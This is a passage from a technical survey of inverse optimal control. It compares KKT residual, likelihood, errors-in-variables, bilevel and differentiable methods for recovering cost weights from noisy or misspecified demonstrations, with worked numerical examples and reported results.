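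The consistency results cover control problems with linear dynamics, convex costs and convex constraints. Nonlinear dynamics usually make the forward problem nonconvex, so even the bilevel estimator is no longer guaranteed to be consistent.

### A tenth of a degree

The amount of noise that inverse optimal control can tolerate depends on the problem, and for arm movements it is discouragingly low. Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, simulated movements with known weights under varying noise and experimental conditions, and used a singular value decomposition of the KKT equations to judge whether the recovered weights were reliable. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) reports that their test system was a planar arm with two joints, and that noise of 0.1° was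 enough to cause large errors in both the weights and the reconstructed trajectories.

The set-up that Bečanović and colleagues used for a similar task suggests why. The arm reaches from a hanging position to a target in 1.2 seconds, sampled every 0.01 seconds. The five features are joint velocity, hand velocity, joint torque, joint jerk and the change in torque, and the last three depend on acceleration. If an analyst computes accelerations by differencing raw angles, an error of 0.1° per sample becomes about 2,400 degrees per second squared, while the acceleration of a smooth 75° movement of this duration peaks at about 300. Smoothing the data reduces the error a lot, but it also distorts the movement.

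A second difficulty is that when features are similar, a better estimator can improve the predictions without recovering the correct weights. Bečanović and colleagues fitted the trajectory instead of the residual, with noise between 0.1° and 10° on each joint. At some noise levels, their method reproduced the trajectory well but returned the wrong weights. They attribute this to correlated features, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, which can replace each other with little effect on the movement.

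Bečanović and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the KKT method on human motion in its current form. That seems right for raw recordings with several similar features, but it is too strong for easier problems. Jin and colleagues recovered the weights of a simulated two-link arm to within 1% despite some noise, although they had the right features and only two weights to estimate. Bečanović and colleagues also point out that studies using the KKT method rarely solve the forward problem with the recovered weights to check whether the solution reproduces the data. Every such study should include this check, which requires only one forward solution per demonstration.

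A follow-up method, which Colombel (2023), in *Projected Inverse Optimal Control*, presents, corrects the trajectory before estimating the weights. In the two-step example, eliminating q from the two control equations leaves

u_1(x_1 + x_2) = u_0 x_2.

Every trajectory that is optimal for some q satisfies this condition, but a noisy recording generally does not. The method projects the recording onto the set of trajectories that satisfy it, so the KKT equations then have an exact solution. For realistic problems, the condition involves the determinant of a large matrix, which is slow to compute. According to Bečanović and colleagues, this forced the method's developers to represent movements as low-degree polynomials.

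### Estimating the noise-free behaviour along with the cost

Statistical methods treat the expert's true trajectory as a further unknown. They differ mainly in what they assume about the noise.

Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, assume that every demonstration is a noisy copy of the same optimal control sequence U. The noise affects only the controls, and the states follow from the known dynamics. They propose two estimators:

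- **For noise with a known type of distribution**, usually Gaussian, the first estimator finds the most probable U and weights given the data. It penalises both the distance between U and the demonstrations and the KKT residual at U. The size of the noise can be unknown, because a sampling algorithm estimates it beforehand.
- **For noise with an unknown distribution**, the second estimator finds the U closest to the demonstrations that satisfies the KKT conditions exactly. This is a form of total least squares. It alternates between estimating U and estimating the covariance of the noise.

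Both are consistent for linear dynamics, quadratic features and linear limits, provided the noise has mean zero and the solver finds the global optimum. The proofs show that the estimate of U converges to the true sequence. The weights can be recovered only if U determines them, so the identifiability conditions still apply.

The experiments were simulations with ten repetitions. The table gives the average root-mean-square error in the weights, with noise as a percentage of the mean control.

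| System | Method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | KKT | 2.38 | 1.41 | 2.89 |
| | Errors in variables | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| Simple car model | KKT | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| | Errors in variables | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Glucose and insulin | KKT | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Errors in variables | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The new estimators were more accurate in every case, by a factor of 11 for the car at 5% noise. At that noise level, the KKT error for the car varied by only about 0.001 between repetitions, so the KKT method gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. This is consistent with bias, but oddly, the error did not shrink when the noise fell from 20% to 5%. Perhaps the data barely determined some of the weights, so even a little noise was enough to distort their estimates.

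Rickenbach and colleagues suggest a KKT estimate from the averaged demonstrations as a starting guess but do not report its accuracy. It would have been a useful comparison, since averaging already removes much of the noise when all demonstrations share one optimal sequence. They used the second estimator for the glucose model because insulin doses cannot be negative, and they say the solver needed very careful tuning for this model.

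Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, use a similar idea but don't require the demonstrations to share a starting state. They assume Gaussian errors in the controls, with a known covariance, and look for the weights whose optimal controls make the recorded ones most likely. A second version also allows for Gaussian errors in the starting state and estimates the true state, which matters because human experts may misjudge where they are starting from.

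For linear systems with quadratic costs and no limits, Menner and Zeilinger prove that the expected log-likelihood is highest at the true weights, up to scale, but that the expected KKT residual is generally not smallest there. In the two-step example, the term σ²(7q² + 6q + 2) causes the difference. Their theorem that the method returns the true weights "in expectation" means that the estimates should tend toward those weights as data accumulate. It does not guarantee that one noisy demonstration will recover them.

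Maximum likelihood also offers a way to decide which limits are active, which noise otherwise makes very difficult. If a sensor reports −4.98 and the limit is −5, the algorithm compares how likely the data are with and without an active limit. Testing every combination of limits would take too long, so it proceeds in three steps:

1. Fit the weights with no active limits and record the likelihood.
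2. For each limit, compute the highest likelihood that any trajectory touching it could have, whatever the cost. Discard the limit if this is no better than the first fit.
3. Test combinations of the remaining limits, starting with the most promising, and stop when no untested combination could beat the best fit so far.

They simulated the trolley from the previous section, with controls between −1 and 1, and a nonlinear variant of it. The cost had four features (the squares of position, speed, control and change in control), each with a true weight of 1. They combined 13 noise levels for the controls with 13 for the starting state, from 0.0001 to 1, and ran 1,000 trials for each pair. They measured error as the relative difference between the optimal controls for the true weights and those for the estimated weights.

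All three methods were exact without noise. As the noise increased, the error of the KKT method rose fastest, and maximum likelihood with an estimated starting state did best. The median computing times on the linear system were 0.15 seconds for the KKT method, 1.2 seconds for maximum likelihood with a known starting state, and 3.1 seconds with an estimated one. The extra time is small for a problem of this size, although the number of combinations of limits could grow quickly on a longer horizon. The comparison somewhat favours maximum likelihood, because it had the correct noise model and directly fits the controls used to calculate the error. Menner and Zeilinger do not report errors in the weights.

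### Noise that the expert plans for

Unlike measurement noise, noise in the expert's own movements affects what the expert does, because a good expert allows for it. In people, this noise grows with the size of the motor command, so more forceful movements are less precise.

Suppose that in the two-step example the executed control has a random error with a standard deviation of c|u|. The expected cost of the last move is then

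q(x + u)² + (1 + qc²)u²,

as if control were more expensive. With q = 1 and c = 0.5, the best last gain is 0.44 instead of 0.5. An analyst who ignores the noise infers q = 0.8, and averaging over many movements does not help, because the expert is cautious in all of them.

*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) models this caution explicitly, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The person in the model also has imperfect senses, whose errors grow with the size of the stimulus, and acts on an internal estimate of the state. The experimenter sees the movement but not the estimate or the motor command. For each candidate cost, the algorithm computes how such a person would estimate the state and act, then approximates the likelihood of the recorded movements. A derivative-free search finds the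 cost that makes this likelihood highest.

They tested it on simulated reaching movements with three unknown weights, for control effort, final velocity and final acceleration. With 100 movements per estimate, the root-mean-square error in the logarithms of the weights was 0.027. It was 1.766 when the algorithm ignored the signal-dependent noise, and 0.702 when it used constant noise of the correct average size. If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors are about 3%, a factor of six and a factor of two. The constant-noise result shows that knowing the average amount of noise is not enough.

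Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Movements simulated with the estimated weights looked very similar to the real ones, but nobody knows the monkey's true weights. In all these tests, they assumed that the dynamics and noise characteristics were known. They argue that researchers often know these fairly well for standard laboratory tasks, which is less likely to be true of driving or walking.

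### Experts who are systematically wrong

The errors-in-variables and likelihood methods assume that the demonstrations are right on average. Schultheis and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally given noisy senses and muscles. Neither assumption covers an expert who makes the same mistake every time. Aswani and colleagues list limited rationality as one source of noise, but their consistency result covers it only if the deviations from optimal decisions average zero.

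Suppose the expert in the two-step example has q = 1 but is short-sighted, choosing each move as if it were the last. The controls are −5 and −2.5, the same as for the far-sighted expert who can move at most 5 units at a time. An analyst who assumes that the expert planned both moves and had no limit gets a least-squares estimate of 0.70. If the terminal weight is free, the fit is perfect but the running weight is wrong. The analyst cannot tell from the data whether the controls reflect a preference, a limit or short-sightedness, and has to decide on other grounds.

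Skalse and Abate (2022) study such mistakes in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call the assumed link between reward and behaviour a behavioural model. The usual models are optimality; Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely; and causal entropy maximisation, in which the demonstrator seeks reward while acting as randomly as possible. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a wrong model to still lead to an acceptable reward.

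A wrong model of the demonstrator's randomness can still lead to the correct optimal policy. Suppose the analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality, but the demonstrator is random in some other way and still chooses the best action most often in every state. Any reward that reproduces the observed probabilities under the Boltzmann model must then make the same actions best, so its optimal policy is correct, although the reward itself may not be.

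Mistakes about how the demonstrator discounts the future can be much worse, because of the telescoping costs from the HJB section. The cost W(x) − αW(f(x,u)) adds up to W(x_0) for someone who discounts each step by α, so an analyst who assumes α can add any multiple of this term to the recovered cost without affecting the fit. If the true discount is different, the term no longer telescopes, and a large enough multiple of it dominates the cost. A mistake about the dynamics f has the same effect. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate characterise how far behaviour can deviate from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given threshold. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

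These results apply only partly to control problems. The harmless case also holds for the two-stage pipeline, which needs only the expert's average control in each state to be optimal. The argument about discounting needs a reward that can include large multiples of a telescoping term, and short feature lists and sign conditions often rule this out. The negative results are therefore most relevant to flexible costs, such as high-degree polynomials, and do not show that every quadratic cost with a few weights is fragile.

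Even when the cost function has only a few weights, the inferred values can still be badly wrong. Suppose each unit of control moves the object by 1.1 units, but the expert believes it moves it by 1. The analyst knows the true figure and assumes the expert does too. If the expert's true q is 1, the last gain is 0.5 and the analyst infers a q of 1.01, which is almost exactly right. If the true q is 9, the last gain is 0.9 and the analyst infers 82. The expert makes the same 10% error in both cases, and the analyst's model fits both recordings perfectly.

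## Methods that solve the forward problem while fitting the cost

Bilevel methods avoid the bias of residual methods, but the analyst has to solve the forward problem again for every candidate cost function. Most recent work tries to solve it fewer times or to learn more from each solution.

### The bilevel problem

Let ẑ be the recorded trajectory and z(θ) the optimal trajectory for the weights θ. The outer problem is

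minimise ‖z(θ) − ẑ‖² over θ,

and the inner problem is the forward problem that defines z(θ). With several demonstrations, the analyst adds up the squared distances.

The rule that fixes the scale no longer affects the result, because doubling every weight leaves z(θ) unchanged. For the expert who dawdles and then rushes, the KKT estimate of q/r depended heavily on this rule, but the bilevel estimate is 0.40 under every rule. The predicted states are 10, 5.9 and 4.2, while the recorded states are 10, 8 and 2, so the analyst can see that the assumed cost explains the recording poorly.

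The estimate depends on the choice of distance. For this expert, it becomes 0.46 if the analyst compares only the states. States and controls have different units, so an analyst who compares both has to decide how many degrees of error in joint angle count as much as one newton-metre of error in torque.

Bečanović and colleagues credit Mombaur, Truong and Laumond's *From human to humanoid locomotion* (2010) with popularising inverse optimal control for human movement. The paper used a bilevel method to learn how people walk and transfer the result to robots. Early bilevel methods typically used a derivative-free outer search, which tries a set of weights, solves the forward problem with them, and chooses the next set using only the distance between the solution and the demonstration. The direction in which to adjust each weight has to be found by trial and error, and every trial requires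 solving the forward problem again. The slowest method in the comparison by Johnson and colleagues worked this way.

### Turning the optimality conditions into constraints

One way to avoid the nested loops is to replace the inner problem with its KKT conditions. Without limits on the states and controls, the result is a single problem:

minimise ‖z − ẑ‖² over θ, z and λ, subject to ∇J(z; θ) + Σ λ_i ∇h_i(z) = 0 and h(z) = 0.

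A KKT residual method fixes the trajectory at ẑ and allows errors in the equations. The single-level method uses the same equations but requires them to hold exactly and lets the trajectory differ from ẑ. In the two-step example, it has six equations and seven unknowns (q, two states, two controls and two multipliers). The solutions therefore form a curve, with one trajectory for each q, and the method searches for the point on this curve closest to the recording. The second errors-in-variables estimator of Rickenbach and colleagues has the same structure.

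The solver updates the weights, trajectory and multipliers together, so it doesn't have to solve the forward problem fully for weights that will be discarded. It can also exploit sparsity, since the equations for each time step involve only that step and its neighbours.

Bečanović and colleagues tested the single-level method on the two-joint reaching task with five features. It took 0.549 seconds on average, against 8.240 seconds for a bilevel version, making it 15 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from using gradients, since the bilevel version had a derivative-free outer search. The single-level method also needs a good starting point, so the algorithm first solves the forward problem once for the initial weights.

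The trajectory fits remained good under heavy noise, even in trials that returned the wrong weights. The median trajectory error was 2.4°, in a trial where the noise was about 2.5° on one joint and 0.1° on the other. The text describes this as an error relative to the true trajectory, but that would be surprisingly large, because fitting five weights to 120 samples should average out most of the noise. The error may instead be relative to the noisy recording.

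The formulation leaves out limits on the states and controls. Bečanović and colleagues argue that people rarely move near their limits, which is a reasonable assumption for relaxed reaching. Other tasks require including the limits, and each one adds a complementarity condition that standard solvers handle badly.

### Differentiating the optimal trajectory

The alternative is to keep the two levels and use a gradient in the outer search. This requires the derivative of the optimal trajectory z(θ) with respect to the weights θ, which is awkward to compute because z(θ) has no formula and comes from an iterative solver. A program could differentiate through every iteration of the solver, which is called unrolling, but it would have to store all the intermediate results.

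Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Pontryagin Differentiable Programming*, obtain the derivative from the optimality conditions instead. It doesn't matter how the solver reached the solution, as long as the solution satisfies Pontryagin's equations. When θ changes slightly, the trajectory and costates must change in such a way that the equations still hold. Write X_k, U_k and Λ_k for the derivatives of x_k, u_k and λ_k with respect to θ, F and G for the derivatives of f with respect to x and u, and subscripts on H for second derivatives of the Hamiltonian. Differentiating the dynamics, the costate recursion and the stationarity condition gives

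X_{k+1} = F X_k + G U_k, with X_0 = 0,

Λ_k = H_xx X_k + H_xu U_k + Fᵀ Λ_{k+1} + H_xθ,

0 = H_ux X_k + H_uu U_k + Gᵀ Λ_{k+1} + H_uθ.

The terminal cost supplies Λ_N in the same way. If the dynamics also contain unknown parameters, the first equation gains a term ∂f/∂θ.

These equations are linear, and they have the form of Pontryagin's conditions for another control problem, with "state" X_k and "control" U_k. Its dynamics are linear and its cost is quadratic, with the linear terms H_xθ and H_uθ. The analyst can therefore find the derivatives with a standard LQR solver, provided H_uu is invertible. One round of the algorithm has five steps:

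1. Solve the forward problem for the current weights, with any solver.
2. Run the costate recursion backwards along the solution.
3. Evaluate F, G and the second derivatives of H at each time step.
4. Solve the auxiliary LQR problem, with one backward pass for its Riccati equation and one forward pass for X_k and U_k.
5. Combine X_k and U_k with the errors in the predicted trajectory to get the gradient of the distance, and move θ a small step against it.

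In the two-step example with the guess q = 2, the forward solution has x_1 = 2.73 and x_2 = 0.91. The auxiliary problem is to minimise

2(X_1² + X_2²) + U_0² + U_1² + 2(2.73X_1 + 0.91X_2),

with X_1 = U_0 and X_2 = X_1 + U_1. Its solution is X_1 = −0.83, X_2 = −0.58, U_0 = −0.83 and U_1 = 0.25. So raising q by 0.01 would bring the object about 0.008 units closer to the target after the first move. The predicted states are already too close to the target, by 1.27 and 1.09 units, so q has to fall. The gradient of the squared distance is 5.56. With a step size of 0.05, q goes from 2 to 1.72, and after four steps it is 1.03.

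The auxiliary problem has the same horizon as the original, so time and memory grow linearly with the number of steps. Differentiable MPC, an earlier method that differentiates an LQR approximation of the forward problem, solves one large linear system covering all the steps, and the computation required grows at least with the square of the horizon. On a pendulum, Jin and colleagues report that their method was about 1,000 times faster per iteration.

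### Experiments on learning costs

Jin and colleagues tested cost learning on a cart with a pole, a two-link robot arm and a quadrotor. For each system, they simulated five optimal trajectories of 40 to 50 steps from different starting states. They fixed the control weight at 1 and learned the weights on the distance to the goal, along with physical parameters such as masses and lengths. In five trials from random initial guesses, the method matched the demonstrations much more closely, and in fewer iterations, than inverse KKT or a neural network trained to copy the controls. They also used the method to train a small neural network as the cost function for the robot arm.

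This is good evidence that the gradients work on systems as complicated as a quadrotor with 13 state variables. The comparison with inverse KKT is less informative. Because the dynamics were also unknown, the KKT problem was no longer a least-squares problem, and all the methods used gradient descent with the same small learning rate. With known dynamics, a correct feature list and perfect demonstrations like these, the KKT equations would have given the exact weights in one step. The evaluation also measured trajectory distance, which only one of the three methods was designed to minimise.

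### The same gradient from dynamic programming

In *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the gradient from Bellman's equation. (This is a different team from the one that studied LQR gains in continuous time.) Differential dynamic programming solves a nonlinear forward problem iteratively. Each iteration replaces the costs and dynamics near the current trajectory with simple local models, works backwards through Bellman's equation to find feedback gains, then runs the system forwards with these gains to get a better trajectory.

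To obtain the gradient, they treat θ as an extra state variable that never changes. After the forward problem is solved, one more backward and forward pass on the enlarged system shows how each control depends on θ. In the two-step example at q = 2, the backward pass gives

δu_0 = −0.83 δq and δu_1 = −0.67 δx_1 − 0.30 δq,

where δ denotes a small change. The forward pass inserts δx_1 = −0.83 δq, so δu_1 = 0.25 δq. These are the derivatives from the auxiliary LQR problem.

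The two methods agree in general because the gradient of the value function serves as the costate. Cao and colleagues proved the equivalence and found negligible differences in simulations of four systems. Computing times were similar for the cart and the robot arm, and the new method was faster for the quadrotor and a landing rocket. The new method also handles equality and inequality constraints. The original Pontryagin method did not, but a follow-up called SafePDP does.

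### Experts who correct disturbances along the way

Real experts react to disturbances, but the usual distance between trajectories assumes that the expert carried out a fixed plan and that errors appeared only in the recording. Suppose a gust of wind in the two-step example pushes the object 2 units outwards after the first move. The expert sees x_1 = 6 instead of 4, and moves by −3 instead of −2. The recording has states 10, 6, 3 and controls −6, −3.

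A bilevel method that compares this recording with the undisturbed plan gives q = 0.64, although every move was optimal for q = 1. The expert's feedback gains are still 0.6 and 0.5. Cao and colleagues therefore propose a closed-loop loss, which compares feedback laws instead of trajectories. Up to a matrix factor, its error at step k is

û_k − [u_k − K_k(x̂_k − x_k)],

where x̂_k and û_k are the recorded values, and x_k, u_k and K_k come from the forward solution for the current weights. The bracket is the control that an expert with these weights would have chosen in the state that actually occurred. At q = 1 it equals the recorded control at both steps, so the error is zero.

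In a linear problem like this one, zero-mean disturbances would average out over many recordings even with the ordinary loss. Cao and colleagues show that they generally do not average out in nonlinear systems, where the gradient of the ordinary loss at the true parameters is a nonlinear function of the disturbances.

In their simulations, the demonstrations came from an expert that used feedback. With the ordinary loss, the parameter error for the rocket grew as the loss fell, and the same happened for three of the four systems once they added constraints. With the closed-loop loss, both the loss and the parameter error fell to nearly zero. When they ran the systems 100 times with new random disturbances, the closed-loop estimates reproduced the expert's trajectories at least ten times more accurately than the ordinary estimates did. The closed-loop gradient took 5 to 25 times longer to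 compute because it involves third derivatives, but the algorithm converged within tens of iterations. All the searches began fairly close to the true parameters.

They also flew a real quadrotor through two gates. The cost had one weight for attraction to each gate, and the weights had to sum to one. From the same demonstration, the ordinary loss gave weights of 0.74 and 0.26, and the closed-loop loss gave 0.45 and 0.55. The true weights are unknown, so the team tested both costs in new situations. With the closed-loop weights, the quadrotor passed both gates when the team changed the horizon, the start, the goal or one gate's position, or made the aircraft 387 grams lighter. With the ordinary-loss weights, it missed the second gate. When the team moved that gate still further away, the closed-loop weights failed too.

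The closed-loop loss is again vulnerable to noise in the analyst's sensors. For an LQR expert, the error reduces to û_k + K_k x̂_k, in which the recorded state multiplies the unknown gain. This is a residual evaluated on raw data, so sensor noise biases it just as it biases a regression for the gain. The closed-loop loss therefore suits demonstrations with large disturbances and accurate sensors, while the ordinary loss suits smooth motion and poor sensors. Many recordings of people contain both disturbances and sensor noise, and neither loss handles that combination.

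### Fitting as a projection onto a surface

All the trajectories that are optimal for some choice of weights form a surface in the space of trajectories. With p features it usually has p − 1 dimensions, because one is lost to scale. In the two-step example it is the curve

x_1 = 10(1 + q)/(q² + 3q + 1), x_2 = 10/(q² + 3q + 1).

A bilevel method looks for the point on this surface closest to the recording. Colombel's projected method has the same aim but describes the surface by requiring a determinant to be zero. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, explain why that works badly with gradient-based solvers. In the two-step example, the determinant is proportional to

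[u_1(x_1 + x_2) − u_0 x_2]².

A squared constraint is never negative, so it is at its minimum, with zero slope, everywhere on the curve where it equals zero. The solver needs a nonzero slope to determine which directions lead off the curve.

Dahmani and colleagues describe the surface by the weights instead, and move along it with the tools of Riemannian optimisation, which deals with searches restricted to curved surfaces. The derivative of the trajectory with respect to the weights is

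−N(NᵀMN)⁻¹Nᵀ J_ω B.

The columns of N are the small changes to the trajectory that respect the dynamics, M contains the second derivatives of the Lagrangian, J_ω contains the gradients of the features, and B describes how the weights can change while still summing to one. Although the derivation is geometric, the resulting problem is the ordinary bilevel problem with a gradient. In the two-step example, with the control weight fixed, the formula again gives −0.83 and 0.25. The practical difference is that Dahmani and colleagues solve one large linear system, while Pontryagin differentiable programming uses a recursion in time.

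Dahmani and colleagues tested the method on recordings of five movements by one randomly chosen person pointing at a bar, using a two-joint arm model and seven features. It took 26.7 seconds on average, against 100.2 for a classical bilevel method. Its average joint-angle error was 4.2°, against 4.4° for the bilevel method. These averages apparently leave out the fifth movement, for which the errors were 8.7° and 19.9° respectively. Dahmani and colleagues suspect that the features could not explain that movement. Five movements are too few to establish a difference in accuracy, but a nearly fourfold gain in speed is what one would expect from adding gradients.

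### Kinks where a limit becomes active

When a control reaches its limit, the derivative of the optimal trajectory with respect to the weights can jump. Suppose again that the expert in the two-step example can move at most 5 units at a time. The limit has no effect for q below 0.618, but above that value the first control stays at −5 however large q becomes. At q = 0.618, the derivative of the first control with respect to q jumps from −3.45 to 0, and that of the second from −0.59 to −1.91. A gradient computed on one side of this point is therefore a poor guide to the other. If the analyst had recorded only the first control, a gradient-based search that started at q = 2 would never move, even if the true q was 0.3, because the gradient at the start would be zero.

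Interior-point solvers smooth the transition by replacing each limit g ≤ 0 with a barrier, −μ log(−g), which grows without bound as the trajectory approaches the limit. The optimal trajectory then bends gradually instead of having a corner, so the derivative exists everywhere. Dahmani and colleagues differentiate this smoothed problem, as do Cao and colleagues in one version of their method. A large μ distorts the predicted behaviour near the limit, but a small one brings back the sharp bend, so analysts usually start with a large value and reduce it.

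Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, prove that under suitable conditions kinks are the worst that can happen. They study linear dynamics in continuous time, fixed upper and lower limits on each control, convex features of the state with unknown non-negative weights, and a known control cost (σ/2)‖u‖² with σ > 0. The forward problem then has exactly one solution for every θ, and the controls for two sets of weights satisfy

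‖u(θ) − u(θ′)‖ ≤ (M‖S‖/σ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

Here M bounds the gradients of the features and ‖S‖ measures how strongly the controls affect the states. A small change in the weights therefore cannot cause a jump in the predicted behaviour. A larger σ means that the expert puts more weight on control effort, so changes in the other weights affect the expert's behaviour less.

They also show that noise of size δ in the recording causes an error of at most Cδ in the weights when δ is small and the estimate is already near the true weights. The proof does not use the derivative of the trajectory, so it also holds at kinks. But it requires the squared distance to grow at least quadratically as the weights move away from their true values, and C is large if this growth is slow. In the two-step example without limits, the squared distance grows as 12(q − 1)² around an expert with q = 1, but only as 0.019(q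 − 9)² around one with q = 9, so the same noise causes about 25 times as much error in q for the second expert. The paper contains no experiments, and its results do not extend to nonlinear dynamics.

### Local minima and false optima

The outer problem is not convex even with exact gradients, and Jin and colleagues state that their method finds only local minima. Cao and colleagues prove that their method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best fit. Dahmani and colleagues compared two methods on the human arm data and got very different weights for one of the five movements. They attribute the difference to multiple local minima.

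A bad initial guess can also leave the search on a plateau. If the analyst starts the two-step example at q = 100, the predicted object reaches the target almost at once, so a slightly smaller q barely changes the prediction. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves q by only 0.001. Searching over the logarithm of q fixes this, because the same step size then reduces q by about 9%.

Nonlinear problems can have jumps as well as kinks. For example, an expert might walk around a pillar on the left. Some weights make the left route optimal and others the right. At the boundary between them, the two routes have equal cost and the optimal trajectory switches sides abruptly. When the weights produce a route on the right, the gradient gives no information about the better fit on the left. If the forward solver finds only local optima, it may stay on the right even for the expert's true weights,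 and the outer search will then distort the weights to compensate.

Single-level methods use KKT conditions as constraints, and these also hold at saddle points and maxima, a further weakness that Bečanović and colleagues acknowledge. Without sign constraints, a single-level method would perfectly fit the two-step controls −30 and −20 with q = −1/2, although these controls are not optimal for that cost. Requiring q ≥ 0 excludes this case because it makes the forward problem convex. With nonlinear dynamics, non-negative weights are not enough to rule out false optima. Bečanović and colleagues saw none in their simulations, but those used linear dynamics and mostly convex features.

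Yu and Wang analyse a formulation that would exclude false optima. It replaces the KKT conditions with the requirement that the fitted trajectory's cost be within ε of the minimum, and they prove that, in their convex setting, its solutions approach those of the bilevel problem as ε goes to zero. For a nonconvex problem, however, checking this requirement means solving the forward problem globally, which the single-level form was meant to avoid. A safeguard that takes less computation is to solve the forward problem afterwards with the recovered weights, from several initial guesses, and see whether any solution has a lower cost than the fitted trajectory. Finding one shows that the fit is a false optimum, while finding none makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

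## What must be known about the expert's cost beforehand

Every method estimates a few unknowns and takes the rest of the problem as given. If a given part is wrong, the method usually still returns weights, and they can look reasonable.

### What each method takes as given

In the table, "form" means that the analyst must know which functions appear but need not know their weights, and "none" means that the method assumes there are none.

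| Method | State cost | Control cost | Terminal cost | Horizon | Limits | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KKT residual (Keshavarz and colleagues, Englert and colleagues) | form | form | form | known | known | known |
| KKT with candidate limits (Menner and colleagues) | form | form | not needed | not needed | inferred | known |
| KKT with an exploratory recording (Qu and colleagues) | quadratic | quadratic | same as state cost | known | none | linear, learned |
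| Online Pontryagin (Molloy and colleagues) | form | form | not needed | not needed | known | known |
| Recovery matrix (Jin and colleagues) | form | form | not needed | not needed | none | known |
| Pontryagin with a Koopman model (Liang and colleagues) | form | form | not needed | not needed | none | learned |
| Polynomial HJB (Pauwels and colleagues) | degree | degree | known | known | known | polynomial, known |
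| Path-based HJB (Jabbari Asl and Uchibe) | form | form | none | infinite | none | partly learned |
| Finite-horizon LQR (Zhang and colleagues) | quadratic | known | none | known | none | linear, known |
| Finite-horizon LQR (Yu, Ni and Jiang) | quadratic | quadratic | known multiple of state cost | known | none | linear, learned |
| Bilevel | form | form | form | known | known | known, at least in form |

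Recent work has removed most of these requirements one at a time. If the costate or multiplier at the end of the recording is left free, the horizon and terminal cost need not be known. Candidate limits can be used in place of known limits, and extra recordings or a learned model in place of known dynamics. Each replacement has a drawback, such as more unknowns, a need for more data or a restriction to linear systems, and no method in the table removes every requirement.

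Every method so far requires the analyst to choose a class of costs. The polynomial method requires the least, because the analyst chooses only a degree, but it then depends on a sparsity penalty to pick one cost among many. Ghanem and colleagues criticise methods based on the KKT conditions, Pontryagin's principle and the HJB equation for assuming partial knowledge of the expert's cost. The criticism is fair, but they also fix the functional form of their own neural cost in advance.

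### What a missing feature does

Suppose an expert with the dynamics x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k wants to be at 1 instead of 0. The expert starts at 11 and minimises (x − 1)² plus squared control over two steps. This is the two-step example shifted by one unit, so the states are 11, 5, 3 and the controls are −6, −2.

An analyst who assumes that the target is 0 lists only x² and squared control. With the control weight fixed at 1, the two control equations are

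−2 + 3q = 0 and −6 + 8q = 0.

The first requires q = 0.67 and the second q = 0.75. Least squares gives 0.74, with residuals of 0.22 and −0.08, which are small next to controls of 2 and 6. Solving the forward problem again with q = 0.74 does not reveal the mistake either. The predicted states are 5.08 and 2.92, which an analyst with ordinary sensors would probably accept as a good fit.

The recovered cost fails when the task changes. An expert who starts at 0 moves to 0.6 and then 0.8, but the recovered cost predicts no movement. The recovered weight is also misleading. It suggests that the expert cares about a quarter less about distance than they really do, when the actual difference is in the target.

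Adding the feature x, with weight s, changes the equations to

6q + s = 4 and 8q + s = 6.

The solution is q = 1 and s = −2. Since x² − 2x is (x − 1)² minus a constant, the analyst has recovered the cost exactly.

### Why a longer list is only a partial answer

One option is to list every feature that might matter and let the method set the irrelevant weights to zero. This worked for the recovery matrix with a few irrelevant features, but Jin, Kulić and colleagues note in *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions* that with a very large list, different combinations of features can explain the same movement.

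This happens quickly. Suppose the analyst had added x⁴ instead of x. The recording from 11 then fits the cost

0.592x² + 0.0042x⁴ + u²

perfectly. The cost is convex, so the recorded behaviour is globally optimal for it, yet it describes an expert whose target is 0. If the list contains x, x² and x⁴, infinitely many costs fit.

Even when the weights are unique, similar features make them unstable. In the equations for x and x², the left-hand sides are 6q + s and 8q + s, which are nearly the same. If the analyst misreads the last control as −2.1, a 5% error, the solution becomes q = 0.9 and s = −1.2, which moves the target from 1 to 0.67. In general, if two features have nearly proportional gradients along the recording, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the residual, so noise determines how the weight is divided. The matrix of equations has a small singular value in that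 direction, and dividing by it magnifies the errors. Bečanović and colleagues had this problem with the joint velocity and joint jerk features in their reaching simulations, and they suggest fitting several movements together.

That works if the movements differ enough. A second recording of the expert, starting at 0, gives 1.6q + s = −0.4. This equation is different enough from 6q + s = 4 that subtracting one from the other gives q = 1 without magnifying the error. The second recording also rules out the cost with x⁴, because an expert with that cost would never leave 0.

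A sparsity penalty, the other common remedy, can select the wrong cost. For example, with the feature list x, x² and x⁴ and the control weight fixed at 1, the penalty selects the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. That sum is 3 for the true cost and 0.6 for the cost with x² and x⁴, so the penalty selects the wrong one. Both have two nonzero weights, so counting features would not separate them.

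The choice also depends on the units. If the numbers above are in centimetres, converting to metres makes the weight on x⁴ 10,000 times larger relative to the weight on squared control, and the same penalty then selects the true cost. Before using such a penalty, an analyst should put the features on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its typical size, and then check whether another reasonable scaling changes which features are selected. The penalty has no effect if the analyst fixes the cost's overall scale by requiring non-negative weights that add up to one, because the sum it penalises is then always one.

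### Testing whether a feature set can explain the data

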